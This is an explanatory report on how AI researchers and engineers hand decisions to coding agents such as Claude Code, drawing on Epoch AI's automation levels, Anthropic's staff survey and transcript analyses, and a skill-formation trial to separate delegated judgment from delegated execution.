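# Evidence on how AI researchers and engineers delegate judgment to AI tools

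## What does it mean to delegate judgment, and how is it measured?

Delegating judgment to an AI tool means letting it decide what should be done in a piece of work, rather than only carry out what a person has decided. AI researchers and engineers are an important group to study because many of them use coding agents, and the work they give these agents goes into the next generation of AI. Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and continue over many steps without new instructions. People still set the direction of AI research if agents only carry out tasks, but if agents also choose what to do, people may lose track of how their own systems came about. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised a version of this worry about its own research, saying that AI that helps build AI could speed up progress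 and also make the resulting systems harder to understand or control.

How much work AI does and how much it decides are separate quantities, so this report distinguishes execution from judgment. Judgment means deciding what to do, which approach to take, what a result means and whether the work is good enough. Execution means carrying out a task whose goal someone has already set. Delegation means letting an AI tool do a piece of work or make a decision, whether or not a person checks it later. Here, a tool "decides" something when its output settles the matter, which implies nothing about what goes on inside the tool.

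### One investigation, decision by decision

Suppose a researcher's newly trained model scores 40% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with known answers) on which the previous model scored 55%. She has a coding agent and wants to know what went wrong.

She first has to decide whether the question is worth asking. Her team may be about to drop this benchmark, or the new model may have a worse problem that would be a better use of her day. Deciding this takes judgment, and she has usually done it before she types anything, since by giving the instruction to investigate she is already treating the question as worth asking.

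Then she has to choose how to investigate. She could read fifty of the wrong answers, rerun the old model under the same settings to check that the comparison is fair, or test the checkpoints (copies of the model that her team saved partway through training) to find out when the score fell. Each method will reveal some causes and miss others. For example, reading answers quickly exposes a formatting problem but helps little in finding a bad batch of training data.

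After she picks the checkpoints, someone has to write a script that loads each one, runs the test and tabulates the scores. Deciding which files to change and which commands to run is execution, but other choices at this stage can affect the results. For example, the script needs a maximum answer length, which nobody has discussed. If the agent sets it too low, the script will cut off the new model's longer solutions and mark them wrong, which could produce the gap she is trying to explain. The definitions above don't solve this problem, because a single task often involves both judgment and execution.

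A researcher finds that a model's score fell during the last stage of training, and that most of the wrong answers contain the right number in an unexpected format. Perhaps the model has lost no skill and the scoring program can't read its answers. Or perhaps the odd format is one symptom of a broader problem with the final stage. To interpret the result, she has to choose between these explanations, because the table of scores doesn't show which is right.

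The researcher must separately decide whether to believe the result. She might find the formatting explanation convincing but still doubt the run behind it, because the sample was small or the agent may have loaded the wrong checkpoint. She can repeat the test, check some answers by hand, or accept the result without further checks. She also has to decide when to stop investigating, and there is no set rule for this. If a repaired scoring program recovers ten of the fifteen missing points, she can look for the cause of the other five or move on.

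Researchers often speak of "research taste", meaning skill in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Exercising this skill involves very little typing. An agent could do nine tenths of the labour in an investigation without making any of the decisions that the researcher would regard as hers. She could also write every line of code herself after asking a chatbot which problem to work on.

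### Four degrees of delegation

Even a single decision can pass to an AI tool to a greater or lesser degree. Take the question of whether the scoring program is to blame:

- AI informs. The agent collects the wrong answers and groups them by format, and the researcher works out what explains them.
- AI proposes and a person chooses. The agent offers several explanations with the evidence for each, and she picks one.
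- AI decides and a person checks. The agent concludes that the scoring program is at fault, repairs it and reports back. She reads the repair and accepts or rejects it.
- AI decides unchecked. The agent repairs the scoring program as one step of a longer job, and the new score goes into the results table without anyone looking at the repair.

These degrees describe individual decisions, so it makes little sense to assign one to a person or a project. The same researcher might accept the agent's choice of answer length without checking it, check its repair line by line, and never ask it which benchmark matters.

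The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A person who chooses from a list can't choose what the agent left off it, and if the list has only one entry, she is just approving it. The boundary between a checked and an unchecked decision is even less clear, because someone who approves fifty changes an hour is formally checking all of them. A reasonable test is whether she would have caught a mistake, for example if the agent's repair had inflated the score by marking wrong answers as right. If she wouldn't have, the AI has in effect decided unchecked, even if the procedure formally includes a check.

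People can also delegate judgment without intending to. The researcher never decided to let the agent choose the answer length. Her instruction didn't specify one, so the agent chose it. If a colleague later asked whether she had delegated that decision, she could honestly say no.

### Epoch AI's levels and phases

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have borrowed from a scheme by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho set it out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Denain, Kwon and Ho found it far too coarse for AI research. The first task under "Computer and Information Research Scientists" could cover almost anything an AI engineer does. They therefore drew up their own list of more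 than sixty tasks, from a literature review and brainstorming, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it.

Epoch AI's post uses only numbers for the levels, but Anthropic labels them AL0 to AL5, for "automation level", when it applies the scale in its R&D Automation Index.

| Level | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None; it adds nothing | All of the work |
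| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional lookup, some brainstorming, polish for a write-up | Works in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task in a meaningful way | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
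| AL5 | Autonomous: does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for judgment. At AL3 the person still makes the decisions. At AL4 the person states what they want and approves the result, so the AI will often choose the approach and make many small interpretations of results along the way. AL4 is therefore close to "AI decides and a person checks", and AL5 is close to "AI decides unchecked". The lower levels fit these categories less well. AL2, for example, could describe an agent that only gathers information or one that proposes every next step.

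The measure is loose because a level describes a whole task, and one task can contain a dozen decisions that people have delegated to different degrees. Writing the checkpoint script might be rated AL4 even though the researcher chose the question, the approach and when to stop. A rise in levels across a company would therefore mean that AI was doing more of the work, but whether it was also deciding more of what the work should be would take further evidence to establish.

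Users of the scale also define its top level, AL5, differently. Epoch AI's definition allows a little human involvement. Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, requires the AI to identify a problem, determine what work it needs, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a human in the loop. A task on which someone spends one minute could therefore reach AL5 under Epoch AI's definition but not under Anthropic's. Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective". The ratings appeared in an Epoch AI newsletter, which carries a notice that its posts give the authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

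The same scheme divides AI research into six phases, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. OpenAI has used them to sort the activity of its coding agents, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes them as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. The benchmark investigation includes all six. Choosing whether to ask falls under Decide, the checkpoint plan under Design, the script under Build and the tests under Run. Reading the result and deciding whether to believe it both fall under Analyze, and telling the team falls under Communicate. The decision to stop does not clearly belong to any phase, though Decide seems the best fit.

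Epoch AI's categories don't cleanly separate judgment (Decide) from execution (Build and Run). Run includes monitoring, in which an engineer watches a training run and fixes problems as they emerge. She has to judge whether a sudden jump in the error rate is harmless, and a wrong call can waste the whole run. Planning also varies in scope. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, an earlier Epoch study, separated planning research directions from planning experiments, and an agent could take over the second long before the first. Denain and his colleagues tried to divide tasks more finely where they call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how well AI will do there. They also concede that the list follows the way humans work now. If AI systems make progress by a quite different route, a record organised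 around these tasks would miss it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An outsider has several ways to find out who decided that the scoring program was to blame, and each fails in different cases.

Surveys are the cheapest method, and they may be the only option for studying engineers at companies that publish no internal data. Researchers can put the same question to many people, compare groups and track change over the years. But surveys rely on self-report, which is what people say about their own work rather than what logs or observers record, and people can't report decisions they never noticed. Wording also matters a great deal, because people at all four degrees of delegation would answer yes to "Do you use AI to analyse results?" Some questions measure something other than delegation. For *Research acceleration*, a report that combines usage data with a staff survey, OpenAI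 asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The answers bear on how much researchers value the agents, but a researcher might give up a great deal for a tool that makes no decisions.

In an interview, the outsider can ask who first noticed the odd format, and what the researcher would have done if the agent had blamed the training data. Interviews are the best way to learn why someone keeps a decision rather than delegating it. But the samples are small, and people tend to tidy up the order of events when they retell them. Interviews also mix practice with prediction. Owen asked researchers both about their current work and about what they expected AI to automate, and their predictions aren't evidence of who decides today.

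Logs don't depend on memory. For each session, one continuous exchange between a person and a coding agent, they can preserve the instructions, edits and commands. They may also include permission prompts, where the agent requests approval before it acts, and interventions, where the person corrects it, redirects it or takes over. An outsider reading the log could find the exact line where the agent changed the scoring program, but not what happened away from the keyboard. If the researcher worked out the cause over lunch and typed "fix the answer parser", the log contains her instruction but not her reasoning. Her approval is also a single click whether she read the change for ten minutes or not at all. Measures of volume, such as spending on agents, are even less direct evidence of how much judgment she delegated.

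Logs can also make an agent look more independent than it was. Claude's users split large jobs into smaller steps, which lets the model correct course along the way. Anthropic (2026) gives this as a reason why its usage records differ from tests on fixed tasks. Splitting up a job is itself a decision, and usually an important one. An analyst who scores each step separately may credit the agent with a series of successes and leave out the user's decision about how to divide the job.

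An observer who sits beside the researcher, or records her screen and asks her to think aloud, can see whether she reads the repair before accepting it. Observation is by far the best way to tell whether a check was real. But it is expensive, so the samples are small and the periods short, and people may check more carefully while someone is watching. It also works poorly for the largest decisions. A team may choose its research direction over weeks of meetings, which an afternoon of observing one researcher would miss.

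The newest method is to have an AI model read the records and rate the tasks, which makes it feasible to cover thousands of them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, for the index Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude studied how staff carry out tasks drawn from work records and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Such ratings miss whatever the records leave out. If the model also tends to credit the AI with choices that a person made, rating more tasks will not correct the error, but comparing a sample with ratings by people who know the work would at least reveal it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

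Whatever the method, companies hold much of the most detailed evidence and control what others may see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access and could publish its broadest conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing more might not have settled matters, since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about it.

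## What do Anthropic's engineers hand over, and what do they keep?

In 2025 Anthropic's engineers gave Claude much of their coding but kept most decisions about strategy and design. The evidence comes from *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's study of its own staff, published that December. In August 2025 a team led by Saffron Huang surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The team also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from February and August of that year.

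The study is useful because it includes both self-reports and logs, but the published results compare them only in aggregate, so they don't show whether a particular engineer's account matches her own sessions. The sample is weaker. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a message in the company's internal chat channels, and 64 answered after the team wrote directly to 207 people in 20 research and product teams. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to take part.

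Anthropic asked respondents for their names at the start of the *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, so the answers were not anonymous either. The company warns that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. But on questions about delegation, an engineer might also hesitate to tell her employer, under her own name, that an AI tool could do most of her job. It is hard to know which way the answers are biased overall.

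### "Involves Claude" and "fully delegate"

On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from the 28% they recalled for a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to Claude.

These results are compatible because the questions measured different things. Anthropic got the 59% by asking people what percentage of their work "currently involves Claude". An engineer who spends a day on a task and asks Claude to explain one error message could truthfully count the whole task as involving Claude, so the 59% is very weak evidence about who made the decisions.

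Anthropic asked its engineers to "estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate", and Anthropic concedes that some people may have taken it to mean no verification at all while others allowed for light oversight. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her week on tests, and Claude could write all of them if she skimmed each one before accepting it. She would tick "0-20%" if she took full delegation to mean never looking, but "20-40%" if she thought it allowed a quick look.

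Another problem is that the question covers work people "could" hand over, which may include work they choose to keep, perhaps because they enjoy it. It is also about work in general and doesn't mention decisions.

Respondents answered in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate nearly a fifth. The average of 59% is also approximate, because it must depend on some convention for turning bands into numbers, such as counting each answer at the middle of its band. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reported that workers could fully delegate "up to 20%" of their tasks, but that was only the lowest band, and some respondents, possibly close to half, had chosen a higher one.

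A looser question can produce much higher figures. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could handle, and roughly half said 30% or more, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. This question is looser because AI can "handle" a task that someone checks closely afterwards. But these were also different people answering at a later date, so wording alone may not explain the gap. Such percentages are unreliable in any case. METR (2026), discussing its own survey of AI use, says the most severe problem with surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

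The engineers' explanations are more informative than the percentages. They described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, particularly when the work was complex or mistakes would have serious consequences. They used Claude in most of their work but still supervised much of it.

Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, such as interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too much effort by hand. In the August transcripts, Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that engineers would normally leave alone. Such work increases delegation without anyone giving up a task they used to do. Someone still has to decide that a dashboard is worth having, though that decision matters less when the dashboard takes little effort to build.

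### What they hand over

Interviewees had developed rules of thumb for choosing which tasks to give Claude. Most of the rules concern how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be and how easily the engineer would notice it.

One interviewee found Claude "absolutely amazing" for tasks that take much less effort to check than to do. Fixing a bug that crashes a program is a good example, because the engineer can rerun the program to see whether it still crashes. Some teams try to make checking even easier. *How Anthropic Teams Use Claude Code*, Anthropic's collection of interviews with heavy users, describes how the team that builds Claude Code sets the agent up to run tests and other automatic checks on its own work, so it can continue for longer and catch some of its own errors. But this also hands part of the checking to Claude. If Claude writes the tests too, it may build the same misunderstanding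 of the task into both the code and the tests, so the tests would pass even though the code is wrong.

Engineers were more willing to let Claude try a component that had few connections to the rest of a project. For example, the Claude Code team asked Claude to add the keyboard shortcuts of Vim, a text editor popular with programmers. The feature wasn't urgent, and a failed attempt could do little harm elsewhere. The team estimated that Claude wrote about 70% of the final implementation on its own, and the feature needed only a few rounds of revision.

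Engineers hand over more when the stakes are low. One interviewee gave throwaway debugging and research code straight to Claude but kept conceptually difficult work and design problems. The Claude Code team makes a similar distinction when working on its own product. For prototypes and peripheral features, engineers let the agent's edits go through automatically and review the result when it is about 80% complete. For core business logic, they give detailed instructions and watch in real time. Being able to undo the work also lowers the stakes. Anthropic's data scientists said they treat Claude Code like a "slot machine" for tedious restructuring of code. They save their files, let it run for 30 minutes, then accept the result or start again. An engineering team working on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) found that first attempts succeeded only about a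 third of the time, which is tolerable if a failed attempt wastes half an hour.

Engineers also hand over work they find **boring**. On average, people said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One engineer reported being less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was. Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't depend on whether Claude would do the task well. An engineer who hands over the documentation and keeps an interesting algorithm may be keeping work that Claude could do well.

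Interviewees described handing over tasks that needed little context, but they meant two different things by context. Some handed over simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One person who didn't know Git (a program for tracking changes to code) or Linux very well relied on Claude to make up for it. Others kept tasks because they knew a great deal that Claude didn't. One engineer called this the "cold start problem". Much of what the engineer knew about the team's code was unwritten, and explaining it would take longer than doing the job. For similar reasons, one interviewee rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

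Two of these rules can conflict, because a person who knows little about an area has good reason to ask for help there but is badly placed to check the answer. Data science and machine learning teams, for example, had Claude write whole applications for visualising model performance, including one of 5,000 lines, in programming languages they barely knew. They could see whether the charts appeared and looked sensible, but would have had more trouble noticing that a chart had silently left out failed training runs. People may not trust AI less when they are less able to check its work. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study that recorded brain activity while people coded with an agent, participants who used the agent on the code they knew least reported higher trust in AI.

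Anthropic's engineers differed in what work they gave Claude. Some used it mainly for peripheral work, to save time. Others preferred to use it in areas they knew well, where they could follow everything it did. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. A newcomer to the area would not have had the experience to see the danger.

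Engineers who follow the low-stakes rule can also hand over judgment without noticing. The quality of a throwaway research script hardly matters because nobody will maintain it, but the team may use its output to choose the next experiment. A task is low stakes only if little depends on its results as well as its code.

### What they keep

Interviewees consistently kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required organizational context or "taste". One engineer said they kept the high-level thinking and design and delegated whatever else they could, from new features to debugging.

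A design decision can need organizational context even when the code is simple. Suppose two ways of storing experiment results would both work, but another team is about to replace the system that one depends on. An engineer who has talked to that team knows which to choose. Claude would know only if someone told it or it could read about the plan in a document. Taste is harder to write down. An engineer might reject a working design because it will be awkward to extend, but struggle to state a rule that would have led Claude to the same conclusion.

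The survey results fit this account. High-level design and planning was among the less frequent uses of Claude, and respondents reported the smallest productivity gains there. Anthropic's comparison included only people who used Claude for the type of task in question, so the small gains can't come entirely from people refusing to try it for planning.

Many interviewees called the boundary a "moving target", because they renegotiated it as the models improved. They usually began with simple requests and moved to harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. By then the engineer would take whatever route it gave and trust that it had considered all the options. The comparison fairly closely describes letting the model choose how to do a task while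 still deciding what the task should achieve.

Other practices fall between keeping a decision and giving it away. An engineer who knew a subject well would tell Claude what to track down, but in less familiar areas would ask it to act as the expert and offer options. The engineer still chooses among those options, but is less able to judge what Claude's list leaves out. Anthropic's API Knowledge team, which works on features such as web search and citations, made Claude Code its "first stop" for any task and asked it which files to examine. Security engineers went from asking for specific snippets of code to letting Claude work by itself, with periodic check-ins. Both teams kept their say over goals but let Claude shape the approach earlier than before.

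How much more work engineers will hand over depends on why they keep it now. Those who do their own planning because Claude does it badly could delegate it to a better model. If Claude lacks context, better documentation might help as much as a better model. People who keep design work because they enjoy it, or because they are accountable for the result, have less reason to delegate it, however good the models become. The study provides stronger evidence about which work people kept than about why they kept it.

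Anthropic asked staff what percentage of their work they expected to be able to delegate fully a year later, but its published report gives no results for that question. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Later models have superseded both, and Anthropic cautions that the patterns may have shifted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude was writing over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by November 2026, but found that companies had still delegated decision-making less than any other part of AI research.

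### The paradox of supervision

Keeping the important decisions is only useful if people can still make them well. Anthropic calls one worry about this the "paradox of supervision": using Claude effectively requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose through lack of practice if they use Claude too much.

Interviewees explained how the loss could happen. An engineer who finds a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to it, but she learns how the system fits together. Claude can take her straight to the problem, which saves time but removes that learning. Another interviewee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, so could no longer recall the details when talking with colleagues. One person worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

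Learning from colleagues may suffer too. One employee estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior staff came to them with questions less often, but acknowledged that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. If taste is hard to put into rules, people acquire it partly by talking with experienced colleagues.

Several engineers were unconcerned. One said that exploring ideas more quickly had sped up learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. A third thought that worrying about getting rusty assumed coding would one day return to how it was before recent models. That last reply misses part of the problem, because the paradox matters as long as somebody still has to recognise when Claude's code is wrong, even if nobody goes back to coding by hand.

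Some staff compared the change to earlier moves toward higher-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing a computer's memory themselves. Most programmers lost a detailed understanding of memory, as one engineer pointed out, and software development carried on. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because a programming language translates instructions by fixed rules, whereas Claude fills the gaps in a vague request with its own choices. For now, programmers still have to check those choices, which they mostly don't have to do with a programming language's translation.

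In the interviews, people worry about losing skills, and a few say they have lost some, but interviews can't establish that AI use is the cause. A randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), provides stronger evidence. In it, 52 programmers did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, and half could consult an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic's post on the trial gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and diagnose errors. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

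Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who relied on it for all their code averaged 39%. Two others who had it generate code, then asked follow-up questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. Groups this small can only suggest an explanation, and participants chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's advantage to having met more errors and resolved them independently.

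The trial supports only part of the paradox. It tested whether people learn a new skill, over at most 35 minutes, with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. It did not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, so the result applies most directly to beginners. Shen and Tamkin suspect that coding agents would harm learning more, because people spend less effort composing questions, but they didn't test this. A senior engineer at Anthropic also distinguished between beginners and experienced engineers, saying that AI helped with problems where they could already recognise the answer, and that this ability came from years of programming "the hard way".

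There is also disagreement about which skill supervision requires. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study of AI-assisted software engineering, participants stressed judgment about a system's architecture and context, which they described as scarce. For several months on one project, AI-generated changes piled up faster than people could review them. The team eventually had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature because of problems with its overall design. An engineer who writes code slowly could still foresee such a failure, but neither the trial nor the interviews show whether someone can learn to do so without first writing a lot of code.

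### What the logs recorded

The transcripts also show these changes. Between February and August 2025, Claude Code worked for longer stretches without human input, and people sent it fewer messages.

| Measure in internal Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
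| Estimated task complexity, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Transcripts that implement new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that involve code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

A tool call is one action by the agent, such as editing a file or running a command, and a human turn is one message from the person. The tool call figures are for the longest uninterrupted run in each transcript, so the typical run was shorter. On the complexity scale, tasks rated around 3.2 included fixing a Python import error, and tasks rated around 3.8 included building a caching system, which stores frequently used data for quick access.

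Anthropic concludes that engineers were delegating more complex work and that Claude required less oversight. The first claim fits the interviews well, but the logs can't establish the second. People sent fewer messages, which could mean that Claude needed less correction, that they wrote fuller instructions at the start, or that they had stopped looking closely. Transcripts also miss any review that happens outside the session. The trend continued after the study. A later Anthropic analysis, using a separate measure, found that human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

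Longer runs are an equally indirect sign of delegated judgment. An agent that reads fifteen files before changing one line makes more tool calls than one that rewrites three files immediately, but it doesn't necessarily make more decisions. Still, each action is another chance for the agent to decide something the instructions left open, so a doubling in run length makes it more likely that Claude was making more of the small choices about how to carry out a task.

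Design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of transcripts. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have become better at such work, but also that teams may have adopted Claude Code for different purposes. Under either explanation, the rise doesn't show that engineers handed over more judgment, because the category covers what a session was about, not who made the decisions in it. Claude could make the main decision in one planning session and not in another. For example, an engineer planning a system to store experiment results might dictate her design and ask Claude to write it up, ask for three designs and pick one herself, or tell Claude to choose a design and start building.

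The category is also narrower than the strategy and high-level design that interviewees said they kept. It covers code design or planning, which could be as modest as working out how to divide a program into files. A team could let Claude plan hundreds of programs without ever asking it which experiments are worth running.

Other changes could also raise the share. A transcript could receive more than one label, so some of the growth may come from sessions in which Claude planned a new feature and then built it. Engineers who used to discuss designs with Claude in an ordinary chat may have moved those discussions into Claude Code, where this analysis could count them. Anthropic sampled transcripts in proportion, so it could measure only relative shares, not how much more planning people did with Claude Code or whether the total amount of any kind of work rose.

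The same figure could also understate how much planning Claude did, because a classifier may label a session as implementation alone even when the user requested a feature and Claude chose the approach. Finding out who made the planning decisions requires separating choices about what to do from choices about how to do it within each session. Anthropic attempted this in 2026 with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

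## Who makes the decisions in a coding session?

Claude Code users make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users make about 70% of planning decisions on average, but only about 20% of execution decisions. Zoe Hitzig and five colleagues based these figures on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. By contrast, the company's 2025 study covered only its own staff.

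### How the classifier divides the decisions

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than researchers, read the individual transcripts. For each session, the model listed all the meaningful decisions and classified each as planning or execution. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about things such as which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, and Anthropic calculated the percentage of each session's planning decisions, and of its execution decisions, that the user made.

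The 70% and 20% are averages of those percentages, which varied between sessions. Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions in some sessions, and the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions in others.

Claude made about three in ten planning decisions, which include choosing an approach and deciding when the work is finished. Both require judgment, so users delegated a fair amount of judgment, though they kept most of it. The division of labour is therefore less clear than Anthropic's description, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

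### A worked example

Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, and the user and Claude split them at the average rates.

| | Total | User | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Execution decisions | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All decisions | 30 | 11 | 19 |

Claude makes most of the decisions in the session, although the user makes most of the planning decisions. Overall, the user makes 11 of the 30 decisions, or 37%.

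The user's overall share depends heavily on the mix of planning and execution decisions. If *p* is the fraction of decisions that concern planning, her overall share is 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.5*p*. At these rates, she would make 53% of the decisions in a session with 20 planning and 10 execution decisions, and 25% in a session with 10 planning and 90 execution decisions. A user who moved from a short job to a long one could still make the same seven planning decisions and see her overall share fall from 37% to 25%, only because the longer job involves more choices about files and commands. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting the two shares separately.

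But even the separate shares depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose the user made seven planning decisions and Claude made three, one of which was a plan with five steps. If the classifier counts each step as a decision, Claude's count rises to seven and the user's share of planning falls from 70% to 50%, even though the session is the same.

Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. Suppose the session is the earlier benchmark investigation. The researcher decides to look into the low score and to test the checkpoints. Claude picks file names, writes functions and sets the maximum answer length, which could skew the scores. Each counts as one of thirty decisions. If the decision to look into the low score had ten times the weight of any other, the researcher's overall share would rise from 37% to 51%. If the answer length had that weight instead,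 her share would fall to 28%. No set of weights is obviously right, and people may not know which decision mattered most until they discover what distorted the result.

Some decisions are also hard to classify. The answer length would probably count as execution, even though it can change the result. Choosing a programming language can reasonably count as execution for a throwaway script, but a team that will maintain a program for years may consider it a central design decision.

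### Longer runs and more expert users

Anthropic also measured how much Claude did between one user message and the next. A typical session had about four such turns. Claude averaged about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output per turn. In about 2% of sessions, it averaged more than 100 actions per turn.

Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. This makes sense because someone who specifies each command has to write more often than someone who leaves the approach open. But the sessions may also have involved different work. A user who wants to change one line can say exactly how to do it, and Claude needs only a few actions, while a request for a whole new application may leave much of the plan to Claude and require many. The comparison therefore doesn't show that leaving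 the planning to Claude would increase the number of actions per turn on the same task.

Claude also did more work per prompt for more expert users. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating has little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, counts as a beginner. If an accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the unusual case it gets wrong, she counts as an expert.

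In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Part of this gap reflects differences in what people were doing and which model they used. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than the raw difference.

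By stating the reconciliation rules, the accountant has made many of the planning decisions before Claude starts, so Claude can work for a long time without further instructions. Someone who asks for "something to tidy up the accounts" might set off an equally long run in which Claude chooses the rules. Both sessions could have the same number of actions, although only the accountant decided what the script should do. Long runs therefore don't show that experts hand over more judgment.

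Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind of task and user, novices succeeded by this measure in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the figure was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Occupation seemed to matter less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

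These results suggest that users' judgment still affects how well the work turns out. Anthropic points out that if expertise became less of an advantage over time, that would suggest models were starting to supply this judgment themselves. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, there are fewer occasions to correct the user, so some of the link may come from success making users look more expert.

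### How far to trust the attributions

The classifier credits each decision to one party, but many decisions involve both. For example, Claude might suggest testing the checkpoints and the researcher might reply "yes, do that". The classifier could reasonably credit either of them. If it tends to credit whoever gives the final approval, the 70% will include many decisions in which users merely agreed with Claude. If it credits whoever made the suggestion, it will miss cases where the user thought hard before agreeing.

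Transcripts also leave out decisions that people make away from the keyboard, so the classifier may understate the user's share. It will overstate that share if it overlooks choices that Claude makes and neither party mentions, such as what to do with failed training runs. It is hard to say which error is larger.

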